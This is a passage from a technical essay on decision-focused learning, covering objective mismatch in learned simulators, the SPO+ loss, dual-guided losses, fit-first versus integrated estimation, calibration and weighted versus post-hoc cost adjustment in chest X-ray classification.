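The clinic can optimise using only the mean gain from each treatment. Total life-years are the number of patients on each treatment times the gain per patient, summed over treatments, so the expected total is the same sum with expected gains. If c is the vector of gains and w the vector of patient numbers, E[c·w] = E[c]·w. The clinic can therefore plan with B's mean of 2 life-years even if no patient gains exactly that. This works whenever the objective is linear in the unknown quantities and the constraints are known. Liu lists routing, matching and ranking among the problems that fit this form, and much of the theory concentrates on it because it is convenient.

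The newsvendor's cost isn't linear in demand. It rises by p for each customer beyond her stock and stays the same when demand is below it, so her average cost is not the cost at average demand. Mean returns are also not enough for an investor who cares about risk as well as return, because they don't show how much the portfolio will fluctuate. The mean can also be inadequate when the unknown quantity is a limit, such as the number of nurses who will turn up.

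Planning with the mean forecast can also fail when the decision-maker will be able to react later. Suppose one road takes 1 hour and another takes either 0.2 or 2 hours, with equal chances. The second road's mean is 1.1 hours, so a driver who has to commit now should take the first. But if she can drive to a junction and see whether the second road is clear before choosing, her trip will take 0.2 hours half of the time and 1 hour the other half, or 0.6 hours on average. A planner who uses only the mean would expect the route through the junction to take 1 hour, and would wrongly send her by a third route that takes 0.8 hours.

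For the newsvendor, one well-chosen number can replace the whole distribution of demand. But Liu cites counterexamples with several products in which no single demand forecast leads to the best stock levels, so the planner has to work with the distribution.

### Learned simulators

The gap can widen when decisions follow one another, because each action changes the situation for the next decision. In model-based reinforcement learning, researchers record what happens when a robot acts, then fit a simulator (often called a dynamics model) that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A planner tries many action sequences in the simulator and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Researchers usually train the simulator only to assign high probability to the recorded next states, so the task's reward isn't used until the planner compares sequences.

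Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and tested how much it matters. They used two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. For each of 1,000 simulators of the first task and 2,400 of the second, they measured the likelihood, which is the probability the simulator gave to recorded moves. They also measured the average reward that a planner using the simulator earned over ten trials.

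When the recorded moves came from expert runs, simulators with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. The pattern weakened as the data covered more of the possible states, and there was no clear trend when the data covered the full range. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the lowest correlation for the half-cheetah was 0.07. The result depends partly on where accuracy is measured. A cart that keeps its pole upright rarely visits most of the states in the full range, so errors there lower the likelihood without affecting the reward.

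A second test tracked cart-and-pole simulators during training. The controller's reward peaked and later declined, while the simulators' prediction error on held-out data was still slowly falling after 500 passes through the training set. Anyone who chose the simulator with the lowest error would have missed the best controller.

For the third test, Lambert and colleagues started with a simulator that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They searched for changes to its last layer, which holds about 1% of the parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that two simulators can look equally good on likelihood and perform very differently. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a simulator with a high likelihood and a low reward, and the first two tests are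 better evidence on that.

There is a guarantee here too, similar to the bound on decision loss but much weaker. As Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the gap between a policy's predicted and real total reward is at most a constant times

√(simulator error) / (1 − γ)²

plus a term that grows as the policy departs from the one that collected the data. γ is the weight on a reward one step later compared with a reward now. If γ is 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies the error term by 10,000. A planner also searches for high predicted reward, so it tends to find the places where the simulator is too optimistic.

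### Learning only what affects value

As a simple remedy, Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight in training to moves close to an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. By 2023 Wei and colleagues had found 46 papers proposing remedies. Some give more weight to data from states the current policy visits. Others derive a single objective for both the simulator and the policy, or pass the final reward back through the planner to adjust the simulator.

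The most common approach changes what the simulator has to predict. The value V(s) of a state s is the total reward one can expect from there on. A value-aware loss takes the next state s′ that really occurred and the states s″ that the simulator predicts, and compares only their values:

(V(s′) − average of V(s″))²

A simulator for a driving game can then get the clouds completely wrong without penalty, since clouds don't affect the score. A related idea, value equivalence, treats two simulators as interchangeable if they give the same value calculations for a chosen set of policies and value functions. As that set grows, fewer simulators qualify, until only one with the true dynamics is left.

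The best-known system of this type is MuZero (2020), which learns to predict rewards and values. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. TD-MPC, another system in the survey, beat the previous best methods across 104 control tasks, using the same settings for all of them. These results show that the approach can work very well, but such systems differ from competing methods in many ways besides the training objective, and TD-MPC also trains its simulator to predict an internal summary of the next state.

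Direct comparisons of the losses give more mixed results. One value-aware method did about as well as likelihood training when the neural network was large enough, and better when the network had fewer layers or the researchers added irrelevant variables to the state. Another method, which matches the direction in which the policy should change, also did better with irrelevant variables in a simple linear task, but the advantage disappeared on harder simulated robot tasks. These results roughly fit the idea that a decision-aware loss helps most when the model can't predict everything accurately.

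Training a simulator only to match value estimates has drawbacks. Early in training those estimates are wrong, and the simulator learns to match them anyway. The economics survey describes 2025 work by Voelcker and colleagues, who found that value-equivalent models of MuZero's type become systematically miscalibrated when conditions differ from those in training. Partly for such reasons, some researchers prefer to keep predicting the state and change only how they score the prediction. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) does this by scoring forecasts many steps ahead, which is closer to how a planner uses them.

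### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) reports a recent case of this mismatch. The researchers trained simulators on 872 human-piloted episodes of a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. In one run, the planner's average score rose to 153 and then collapsed, while the simulator's prediction error kept falling. The score collapsed in five of eight runs that differed only in their random starting point. Among five runs that the researchers compared more closely, the one with the worst prediction error late in training had by far the best final score.

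They then looked for a warning sign that would not require flying the spacecraft. None of the 108 summary statistics they screened predicted the collapse better than chance, and the most promising one failed on new runs. They also withdrew a claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that a measure of their own could predict the collapse. A run with the same settings and random seed collapsed on one model of graphics card but not on another. They advise testing the planner on the real task, at least a little. On a second task, moving a simple robot arm to a target, none of the eight runs collapsed, so it is unclear how common the problem is elsewhere.

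If a simulator is accurate everywhere the machine goes, it matters little which goal it was built for. *Precision at Speed* (2026) describes three simulators of a hydraulic excavator, each learned from an hour of data collected under a different control objective. The researchers used every simulator with every objective. On ordinary targets, all nine combinations kept the average error near one centimetre. The choice of simulator made a small difference only in the most aggressive setting.

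Much recent work uses "world models" that predict video, so that a robot can preview the results of its actions. Developers often judge these models by how good the video looks. In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 14 of them on 16 measures of video quality. The combined score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the models' usefulness for generating training data, and only 0.360 with success at planning a robot's actions. The last two figures are uncertain because the researchers tested only six of the models on those jobs, with two tasks each.

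*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested video models in a simulated building, where an agent has to move around to identify a partly hidden object. Without a video model, the agent succeeded 50.3% of the time. A model with 14 billion parameters raised this to 58.3%, while one with 1.5 billion reached 61.0% after extra training on actions and the views that followed them. A commercial model without this extra training did best, at 64.8%. Image quality did not predict success well, but success rose with "controllability", measured by how closely the predicted views matched the real views after an action.

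That measure of controllability is itself a kind of prediction accuracy. These results are therefore evidence against judging a simulator by how it looks, but weaker evidence about whether accurate prediction leads to good control. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, treat all of this as another case of objective mismatch. That seems right about the evaluation habits, but it blurs the difference between visual quality and prediction accuracy. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) similarly finds that researchers who train robots with simulated people mostly score those people on how closely they resemble real ones, rather than on how much the robot learns from them.

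Yu and colleagues also surveyed roughly forty papers that use world models to choose or test actions. About a dozen checked whether the model ranks fixed policies in the right order. Almost none took a plan optimised inside the model and compared its predicted reward with the reward it earns in reality.

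## Training a model on the cost of its decisions

Value-aware losses carry part of the objective into the training of a simulator. Decision-focused learning does the same for forecasts, by training the forecasting model on the decision loss itself. The forecast and the optimiser stay separate, as in predict-then-optimise, and only the training loss changes. For each past case, training repeats four steps:

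1. The model forecasts the costs, ĉ = f(x, θ).
2. The optimiser finds the best plan for that forecast, w(ĉ).
3. The computer scores the plan by its decision loss at the true costs, c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c).
4. It works out how a small change in each parameter would alter this loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

The fourth step is the hard one. A parameter affects the loss by changing the forecast, which changes the plan, which changes the cost. But in a linear program, a small change in the forecast almost never changes the plan. If the clinic's model forecasts 0.5 life-years for treatment B when the truth is 2, the forecast should be higher. But a forecast of 0.51 gives the same plan and the same loss, so the slope of the loss is zero and training leaves the parameters unchanged.

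Searching for the best parameters without using slopes is also hard. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) shows that the number of errors a yes-or-no classifier makes is a special case of the decision loss, and minimising even that number can be intractable for large problems. In practice, researchers train on a substitute loss that has useful slopes.

### The SPO+ loss

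The best-known substitute is Elmachtoub and Grigas's SPO+ loss (SPO stands for "smart predict, then optimise"):

SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w(c) − c·w(c)

where w ranges over all allowed plans. The idea is easier to see after some rearranging:

SPO+(ĉ, c) = (2ĉ − c)·w(c) − min over w of (2ĉ − c)·w

The costs 2ĉ − c are what the forecast would be if its error were twice as large. The loss is how much worse the truly best plan would be than the optimal plan at those costs. It is zero only if the truly best plan would still be optimal with the error doubled, so training pushes forecasts some distance away from the point where the decision changes.

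For the clinic, with the signs reversed because it maximises life-years, the losses are:

| Forecast for B (truth: 2) | Squared error | Decision loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 1.21 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.64 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 324 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the SPO+ loss from 12 to 10.4, even though the plan stays the same. The slope of the loss is twice the difference between two plans, w(c) and w(2ĉ − c). The computer can find w(c) before training starts, but it has to solve for w(2ĉ − c) at every update because the forecast ĉ changes.

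Elmachtoub and Grigas derive the formula from the decision loss in steps that can only raise it. For any number α, the decision loss is at most

max over w of (c − αĉ)·w + α·ĉ·w(ĉ) − c·w(c)

because w(ĉ) is one of the plans in the maximum. This bound becomes exact as α grows. They fix α at 2 and then replace ĉ·w(ĉ) with ĉ·w(c), which is never smaller. That last step makes the loss convex in the forecast, so for a straight-line model the search can't get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest.

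A substitute loss is only worth minimising if the forecast that minimises it also minimises the original loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ meets this requirement when the model can be any function, the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean, and one plan is uniquely best for the mean costs. The forecast that minimises SPO+ is then the mean itself. But the mean also minimises ordinary squared error, and meets the same requirement under weaker conditions, so this result gives no reason to prefer SPO+.

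Minimizing SPO+ loss can also lead to the wrong decision when the distribution of costs is asymmetric. Suppose an optional activity saves 1 seven times in ten and costs 9 the other three times. Its mean cost is 2, so the planner should leave it out. But the average SPO+ loss is lowest at a forecast cost of −0.5, which would lead the planner to include it. Delays and repair bills are often skewed in this way.

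### Smoother solvers, learned losses and prices

A second approach changes the optimiser so that its plan moves gradually. Suppose the clinic's optimiser subtracts a small penalty, 0.05 times the square of the number of B patients. Instead of jumping at a forecast of 0.8, the number of B patients then climbs steadily from 3 to 8 as the forecast rises from 1.1 to 1.6, so the loss has a slope in that range. A larger penalty would widen the range but also pull the plans further from the ones the clinic wants.

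Once the plan changes smoothly with the forecast, the computer can differentiate it. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, start from the equations that any optimal plan must satisfy. If the forecast changes slightly, the plan must change so that the equations still hold. This gives linear equations for the plan's rate of change, which the computer solves after finding the plan. Their method needs no added penalty when the objective is already curved, as when costs rise with the square of a shortfall.

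Other methods learn the loss. Liu describes one from 2022, locally optimised decision losses. For each past case, it tries many forecasts around the truth, records the decision loss of each, and fits a simple convex function to the results. The forecasting model then trains on that function without calling the solver. A later version shares what it learns across cases. Another option is to train a network to imitate the solver or to output the plan directly. In all of these methods, errors in the learned part carry over into the training of the forecasting model.

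*A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025) introduces dual-guided losses, which use dual values to avoid most of the solving. When an optimiser solves a linear program, it also finds a dual value for each limited resource, which is the gain from having one more unit of it. At the clinic, an extra nurse-hour would go to treatment A and add 0.2 life-years, so the 4 hours a B patient needs are worth 0.8 life-years. The clinic can then decide on each B patient separately instead of solving one large problem, and should treat those whose forecast gain is above 0.8 life-years.

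The method then replaces each choice with a probability. For every option i in a group from which the planner must pick one,

probability of i ∝ exp((forecast value of i − price of the resources i uses) / τ)

where τ controls how sharply the probability favours the best option. With τ = 0.5, raising the forecast for B from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the probability of treating a B patient from 0.35 to 0.40. The loss is minus the average true value of the options, weighted by these probabilities, so it falls smoothly as the forecast improves. In practice, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues found this loss hard to minimise when capacity was tight. They subtract the resource prices from the true values as well, and add some squared error.

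The dual values become outdated as the forecasts change, so the computer can solve the full problem again every U passes through the data. With 1,000 records and 100 passes, SPO+ needs about 100,000 solves during training, while a dual-guided loss with U = 20 needs 5,000.

### A shortest-path test

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on an artificial road network, a 5×5 grid with 40 one-way roads. A driver goes from the north-west corner to the south-east corner and can only move south or east. The cost of each road depends on five observable features:

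cost = ((z + 3)^deg + 1) × noise

where z is the sum of a random selection of the features, about half of them, divided by √5. The researchers set deg to 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8. At degree 1 the true relation is a straight line. Moving z from one standard deviation below its average to one above raises a typical road's cost by about 40% at degree 1 and about 45-fold at degree 8.

They fitted straight-line models with SPO+, squared error and absolute error, so raising the degree made all three more misspecified. They also fitted random forests, which average many decision trees and can follow curves. They ran 50 trials for each combination of settings, with 100, 1,000 or 5,000 training records and either no noise or noise of up to 50%. They scored each model by the extra cost of its chosen routes on 10,000 new cases, as a share of the lowest possible cost.

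At degrees 1 and 2, the three straight-line methods did about equally well, with squared error slightly ahead when there was noise. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally did best. With 1,000 records at degrees 6 and 8, random forests beat squared error and matched absolute error, but SPO+ did much better than all three. With 5,000 records, the forests did about as well as SPO+.

That last result suggests that SPO+ was compensating for a model too simple for the data, and that a more flexible model could get the same benefit from accurate forecasts once it had enough records. A second test, on choosing a portfolio from 50 assets, showed a similar pattern, but the relation had to be more strongly curved before SPO+ did better. Both tests used synthetic data with the misspecification built in.

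### Scheduling electricity generation

Donti and colleagues used more than eight years of real data from an electricity grid. Each day, an operator must schedule generation for each of the next 24 hours without knowing demand. In their version of the problem, the penalty is 50 for each unit of shortage and 0.5 for each unit of excess, plus a penalty on the squared mismatch. A constraint limits the change in generation from one hour to the next.

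The researchers compared three versions of a neural network that forecasts demand from the previous day's demand, temperatures and the calendar. The first minimised squared error. The second did the same but periodically gave more weight to the days that had been expensive. The third started from the first and was trained further to minimise the cost of the schedules. The researchers trained all three on seven years of data and tested them on the following 1.75 years, repeating the experiment ten times.

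The first network had the smallest forecast errors, as expected. The third network's costs were 38.6% lower than the first's and 8.6% lower than the second's. If the first network's cost is 100, the second's is about 67 and the third's about 61. Simple reweighting achieved most of the gain, but its results varied a lot between runs, and it only works when each record has its own cost.

The first network's optimiser already took account of the penalties and the typical size of past errors, so it scheduled spare generation. But its calculations assumed that forecast errors follow a bell curve with the same spread every day. Donti and colleagues knew this was false, but kept the assumption because it is common and makes the calculations easy. Training a network on cost let it shift its forecasts to compensate for the false assumption. A better description of the errors might have achieved some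 of the same saving, but the experiment didn't test this.

Their other results were weaker. On six years of electricity prices, training a forecast on a battery's profits and wear gave better average results in all four settings, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, the ordinary method did best when both the true relation and the model were linear. When the true relation was curved, training on cost did much better with a linear model. It also did better with a neural network flexible enough to represent that relation, at least with the amounts of data they tried.

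### A benchmark from 2025

By 2025 there were enough methods that speed mattered as much as accuracy. Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues compared their dual-guided loss with squared error, SPO+ and a differentiable solver on two problems. The first was a simulated refugee placement problem, in which 10 or 50 people had to be assigned to three locations with limited capacity. The second was to select the most valuable of 24 or 48 time slots within a budget, using Irish electricity-market data.

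| Training method | Solver work for each training case |
|---|---|
| Squared error | None |
| SPO+ | One solve per update |
| Differentiable solver | One solve per update, plus differentiating the solution |
| Learned loss | Many solves before training, none during it |
| Dual-guided loss | One solve every U passes |

In all four tests, the dual-guided loss reached a low decision loss far sooner than SPO+ or the differentiable solver. On the two larger problems, the differentiable solver eventually did best by a modest margin, but it took roughly 100 times as much computing time. A version of the dual-guided loss that solved each training problem only once, before training, also did well.

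The comparison left out learned losses and versions of SPO+ that reuse old solutions, which are both meant to reduce solver calls. It therefore shows that frequent solving is often unnecessary, but not which method that uses few solver calls is best. The dual-guided loss applies only to problems in which the planner picks one option from each group, though these include many common problems, such as shortest paths. Its guarantee of a vanishing decision loss holds only if the linear version of the problem has whole-number solutions, which the time-slot problem generally lacks.

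Even when solving the optimization problem takes less computation, the shape of the decision loss still makes training difficult. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) compared the gradients of the decision loss with those of a prediction loss while training a model to allocate a budget. The prediction gradients were typically 10 to 1,000 times as large, and the two usually pointed in conflicting directions. Training on a plain average of the two losses would therefore have been almost the same as training on the prediction loss alone. Jeon and colleagues instead scale both gradients to the same length and update the model in the direction halfway between them. In one version, they gradually reduce the weight on prediction, reasoning that accuracy helps most early in training. They report lower decision losses and steadier training on three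 problems.

### When fitting first is better

The experiments mostly favour training on decisions when the model is misspecified. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to choose the parameters of a probability model. Estimate-then-optimise picks the parameters that make the recorded data most probable, then optimises the decision. Integrated estimation picks the parameters that lead to the decisions with the lowest cost on the recorded data. The paper proves that, with enough data, estimate-then-optimise does better when the model family contains the true distribution.

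If the model family contains the true distribution, both methods approach the best decision, and their average decision losses shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. In the large-sample limit, estimate-then-optimise is no more likely than the integrated method to exceed any given loss, so its advantage holds across the whole distribution of losses, not just on average. This is because the loss near the best decision depends roughly on the square of the error in the parameters, and no standard estimator has a smaller large-sample error than one that makes the data most probable. Liu explains that the decision loss also discards information, because two forecasts that lead to the same plan have the same loss.

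If the model family does not include the true model, both methods may fall short of the best decision. As the data grows, the integrated method approaches the best decision that the family can produce, while estimate-then-optimise approaches the decision produced by the model that fits the data best, which may be worse.

The newspaper seller, whose best order is the 0.75-quantile of demand, shows both cases. Suppose she assumes an exponential distribution, in which low demand is the most common and high demand steadily rarer. This family has a single parameter, the mean, and its 0.75-quantile is 1.39 times the mean. To fit first, she multiplies average past demand by 1.39. The integrated method picks the order that would have cost least on the recorded days, which is the 0.75-quantile of the records. For large n, her average extra cost per day compared with the best order is:

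| True demand | Fit first | Integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential with mean 50 | 48/n | 75/n |
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 100 | 0.65 + 32/n | 38/n |

In the first row her assumption is right, and the average makes better use of the records than the quantile does. In the second row it is wrong, and fitting first leads her to order about 69 papers however many records she has, when the best order is 75. With 100 days of records, her extra cost is about 0.97 if she fits first and about 0.38 with the integrated method.

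Real models are never exactly right and, taken literally, the 2023 result means that even the smallest misspecification reverses the ranking once there is unlimited data. These rankings don't cover a slightly misspecified model with limited data. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case by splitting the decision loss into a fixed part and two parts that shrink as the sample size n grows, one like 1/√n and the other like 1/n.

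The fixed part is never larger for the integrated method. Its 1/√n part is zero, because the method leads towards the lowest point of the expected cost, where small errors in the parameters barely affect it. Estimate-then-optimise may lead towards a point where the cost still slopes, as it does when the seller orders 69 papers. A run of busy days then improves her order and a run of quiet days worsens it, so her results vary more. The paper calls these two advantages a "universal double benefit" because neither ever favours estimate-then-optimise, whatever the model.

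Only the 1/n part can favour fitting first, and it does so when the model is right or nearly right. Suppose demand were so close to exponential that the noise terms in the first row of the table hardly changed, but fitting first had a fixed loss of 0.05. Fitting first would still have the lower average cost until the seller had about 540 days of records. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that, for a slightly wrong model, fitting first makes very large losses less likely, apart from an error term that shrinks with more data. This formal result doesn't establish that fitting first is better overall.

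An analyst rarely knows how wrong a model is, and so can't choose a method from the theorems alone. But the theorems are a reason to compare the two methods' decision loss on held-out data, and to expect less benefit from decision-focused training as the model family becomes more flexible.

### What it costs to use

The most obvious drawback is computing time. A route or a staff rota may take seconds or minutes to optimise, and training can require repeating that optimisation for every record on every pass. Analysts also repeat the training many times to choose settings. If they fit a forecast first, they don't need a solver until someone has to make a decision.

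The method also requires the costs of the rejected plans, and Liu notes that the true costs may be only partly observable. A driver who takes one road doesn't find out how long the other would have taken, and a clinic that gives a patient treatment A doesn't see how the patient would have responded to B. A model can still be trained with squared error on the recorded outcomes, though these may be a biased sample.

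Finally, forecasts from a model trained on decision loss are tied to one decision problem. In one of Elmachtoub and Grigas's examples, with two roads and 20 records, the lines that minimise the decision loss choose the right road every time but look nothing like the data. The clinic's model could forecast 20 life-years for treatment B and still have an SPO+ loss of zero. Suppose the clinic then introduced treatment C, which also takes 4 hours, adds 3 life-years and has 8 places. The optimiser would put B first, treating eight patients with B and two with C, for a gain of 22 life-years. With the correct value of 2 for B, it would treat two patients with B and eight with C, for a gain of 28.

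Adding some squared error to the training loss keeps the forecasts closer to real quantities, and Donti and colleagues expect most users to do this. This only partly solves the problem, because the decision term still reflects the treatments, constraints and goal used in training. If any of these changes, the clinic may have to train the model again, with another round of solver calls.

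## Learning first and choosing the objective afterwards

The clinic can avoid retraining its model for each new objective if the analyst trains it to give accurate probabilities and whoever makes the decision applies the costs afterwards.

### Cost thresholds

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for pneumonia. Treating a healthy patient costs C(false alarm), leaving a sick one untreated costs C(miss), and the right choice costs nothing. If the probability of pneumonia is p, treatment has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and no treatment has an expected cost of p × C(miss). The doctor should treat when

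p ≥ C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

This is the odds rule from the first section, rewritten for a probability. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If it is 9 times as harmful, the threshold is 10%. When the same model forecasts 5%, a doctor using the first ratio treats the patient and a doctor using the second doesn't. With more than two options, the doctor picks the one with the lowest expected harm.

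If a model's probabilities are correct, a decision-maker can use them to minimize expected loss, whatever the loss function is. This matters most when nobody knows the loss function at the time of training. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan et al., 2021) gives medical examples. The probability that someone has an infectious disease can inform whether they should go for a walk and whether they should work in a nursing home, where a mistake would do far more harm. A forecast of heart disease may inform decisions about daily aspirin, a much riskier procedure, or treatments that don't exist yet.

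### Calibration

Real models don't output the true probabilities. Calibration is a weaker property, which means that the event happens in a fraction p of the cases to which the model gives probability p. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that a perfectly calibrated model gives to a decision-maker who treats its forecasts as true probabilities. The first, "no surprises", is that her average cost will equal the cost she calculates from the forecasts. The second, "no regrets", is that no other way of turning the forecasts into actions would have a lower average cost.

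A calibrated forecast can still lead to poor decisions. Take 1,000 patients, half with a 0.2% chance of pneumonia and half with a 3.8% chance, and a model that gives all of them 2%. The model is calibrated, since 20 of the 1,000 are ill. Suppose a doctor scores the harm of a miss as 99 and of a false alarm as 1. Using the model, she treats everyone, which causes 980 false alarms. The total harm is 980, as she expected, compared with 1,980 if she had treated nobody. If she knew the true probabilities, she would treat only the higher-risk half, and the total would fall to 580, from 481 false alarms and one miss. Calibration means that she can't do better by using the same forecasts differently, not that the model has learned all it could about the patients.

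Calibration is also hard to verify. One measure of miscalibration is the most that any decision-maker could reduce their loss by adjusting the forecasts before using them. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues show that no finite sample is enough to estimate this measure if every possible adjustment is allowed. Estimation becomes feasible if the adjustments must keep the forecasts in the same order.

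A common repair method that works within that limit sorts past cases by forecast and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with the higher forecast had the lower rate of events. It then replaces each forecast with the rate in its group. The paper proves that, with enough data, this one repair does nearly as well as the best order-preserving adjustment for each set of costs. But the repair can't separate the two halves of the doctor's patients, because they all have the same forecast.

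### Weighted training on chest X-rays

Analysts often build the relative harm of different errors into training by multiplying the loss on the more important cases. If missing pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they give each pneumonia case 99 times the weight of a case without pneumonia. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this weighting gives better results by the decision-maker's own standard.

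They compared two methods. Weighted training minimises −w(y) × log p(y), where y is the true class, p(y) is the probability the model gives it and w(y) is its weight. The other method trains on ordinary log loss, which gives a probability q(y) for each class, and applies the weights afterwards:

adjusted probability of y = w(y) × q(y) / sum of w(k) × q(k) over all classes k

With two classes and weights of 99 and 1, a probability of 1% becomes 50%, so picking the class with the higher adjusted probability is the same as using the 1% threshold. Autor and colleagues prove that if q is correct, the adjusted probabilities minimize the expected weighted loss.

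The same formula corrects for a change in how common a disease is, if each class's weight is its new frequency divided by its old one. Suppose a hospital trains a model on X-rays from a place where 1% of patients have pneumonia, then uses it where 5% do. A forecast of 10% becomes about 37%. This works only if sick lungs look the same on X-rays in both places, and healthy lungs do too.

For the main test, the researchers used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or with no finding. They trained a 121-layer neural network on 70% of the images and kept 20% for testing. They gave a weight of 99 to pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and infiltration (a shadow on the lung), each in a separate experiment. In a further experiment, they weighted every class by the inverse of its frequency. They also trained a vision transformer, a different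 kind of network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes. They put the extra weight on the hardest class, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They scaled the weights so that a model predicting from the class frequencies alone would start with the same loss under either method.

The table gives average results on the test images over five runs of each experiment. "Utility" is the score for the final classifications. Each correct answer earns the weight of its class, so higher is better.

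| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, later adjustment | Utility, weighted training | Utility, later adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
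| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Later adjustment had a lower weighted loss than weighted training in all seven experiments, by 1% to 7% on the X-rays and by 15% and 27% on the pictures. In every experiment except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. Utility improved less, and in two cases not at all, because a better probability often leads to the same classification. The 27% reduction in loss for cats raised utility by only 0.001.

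These figures come from the best point in each training run, chosen on the test images, which makes both methods look better than they are. That doesn't seem to explain the difference, since for pneumonia, later adjustment did better after every pass through the data. The adjustment was essential, because without it the unweighted network had a higher weighted loss than the network trained with weights.

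### Why weighting might hurt

Autor and colleagues explain the result with a distinction between choosing and learning. The choice of loss determines which output is best given what the model has learned so far, and how much the loss falls when the model learns to tell more cases apart. Weights of 99 to 1 lead to the right choices, but they also push most outputs close to certainty. A patient with a 30% chance of pneumonia gets an adjusted probability of 97.7%, and one with a 70% chance gets 99.6%. Learning to distinguish the two patients then lowers the loss very little, and because training follows the slope of the loss, the model gets a weaker signal for learning the difference.

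The size of this effect depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a model for a yes-or-no problem starts by giving everyone the average risk and then learns to sort people into two equal groups:

| What the model learns | Fall in log loss | Fall in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone becomes 30% and 70% | 12% | 6% |
| 1% for everyone becomes 0.5% and 1.5% | 2% | 5% |

Weighting halves the gain from learning in the first row and doubles it in the second. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, but those include the region around the 1% threshold, where the doctor most needs to tell patients apart. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, so it isn't obvious that weighting made learning about pneumonia less rewarding. Weighting did reduce the reward for telling the other diseases apart, which a network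 might need to learn to recognise pneumonia well.

Random noise may be a simpler explanation. The training set contained roughly 190 pneumonia images out of 64,000, and a weight of 99 gives those 190 images about 23% of the total weight, so the fitted network depends heavily on a few images. The paper considers a related statistical explanation, that unweighted fitting makes better use of the data. Its objection is that unweighted training should then have performed better even without the adjustment. This objection is weak because unadjusted probabilities ignore the weights and would score badly on a weighted loss under either explanation.

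Weighted training could also have found the better network. These networks calculate a score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities. The later adjustment has the same effect as adding log w(y) to each class's score, which gives another network of the same kind. Either the search missed this solution, or the solution it found worked less well on new images. We can't tell which happened from the losses on test images.

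The result is consistent, but it comes from two image-classification applications and almost entirely from one ratio of weights. Caplin, Martin and Marx had earlier studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found an effect that was statistically significant but economically small. The result also applies only to reweighted prediction losses. In the electricity study by Donti and colleagues, training on the cost of decisions helped because the ordinary forecast came with a false assumption about its errors. By contrast, the X-ray network already gave a probability for every class, which was all the later step needed.

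For classification with known costs, I suggest only that an analyst try unweighted training with a later adjustment before putting weights into the loss.

### One forecast for many objectives

Adjusting to an objective after training is sure to work if the predicted probabilities are correct, but not if they are only calibrated. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues instead proposed omniprediction, which requires the same forecasts to lead to good decisions for many objectives.

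A simple model sometimes can't serve every objective. Suppose the chance of an illness is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two test results. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the doctor should treat when x₁ ≥ x₂. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, she should treat when the chance of illness is at least 20%, which means x₁ ≥ x₂/4. On a graph of the two results, the boundary for each rule is a straight line, but the lines have different slopes, so no single weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ ranks patients correctly for both. Recalibrating the sum doesn't help, because patients with the same sum still get the same forecast.

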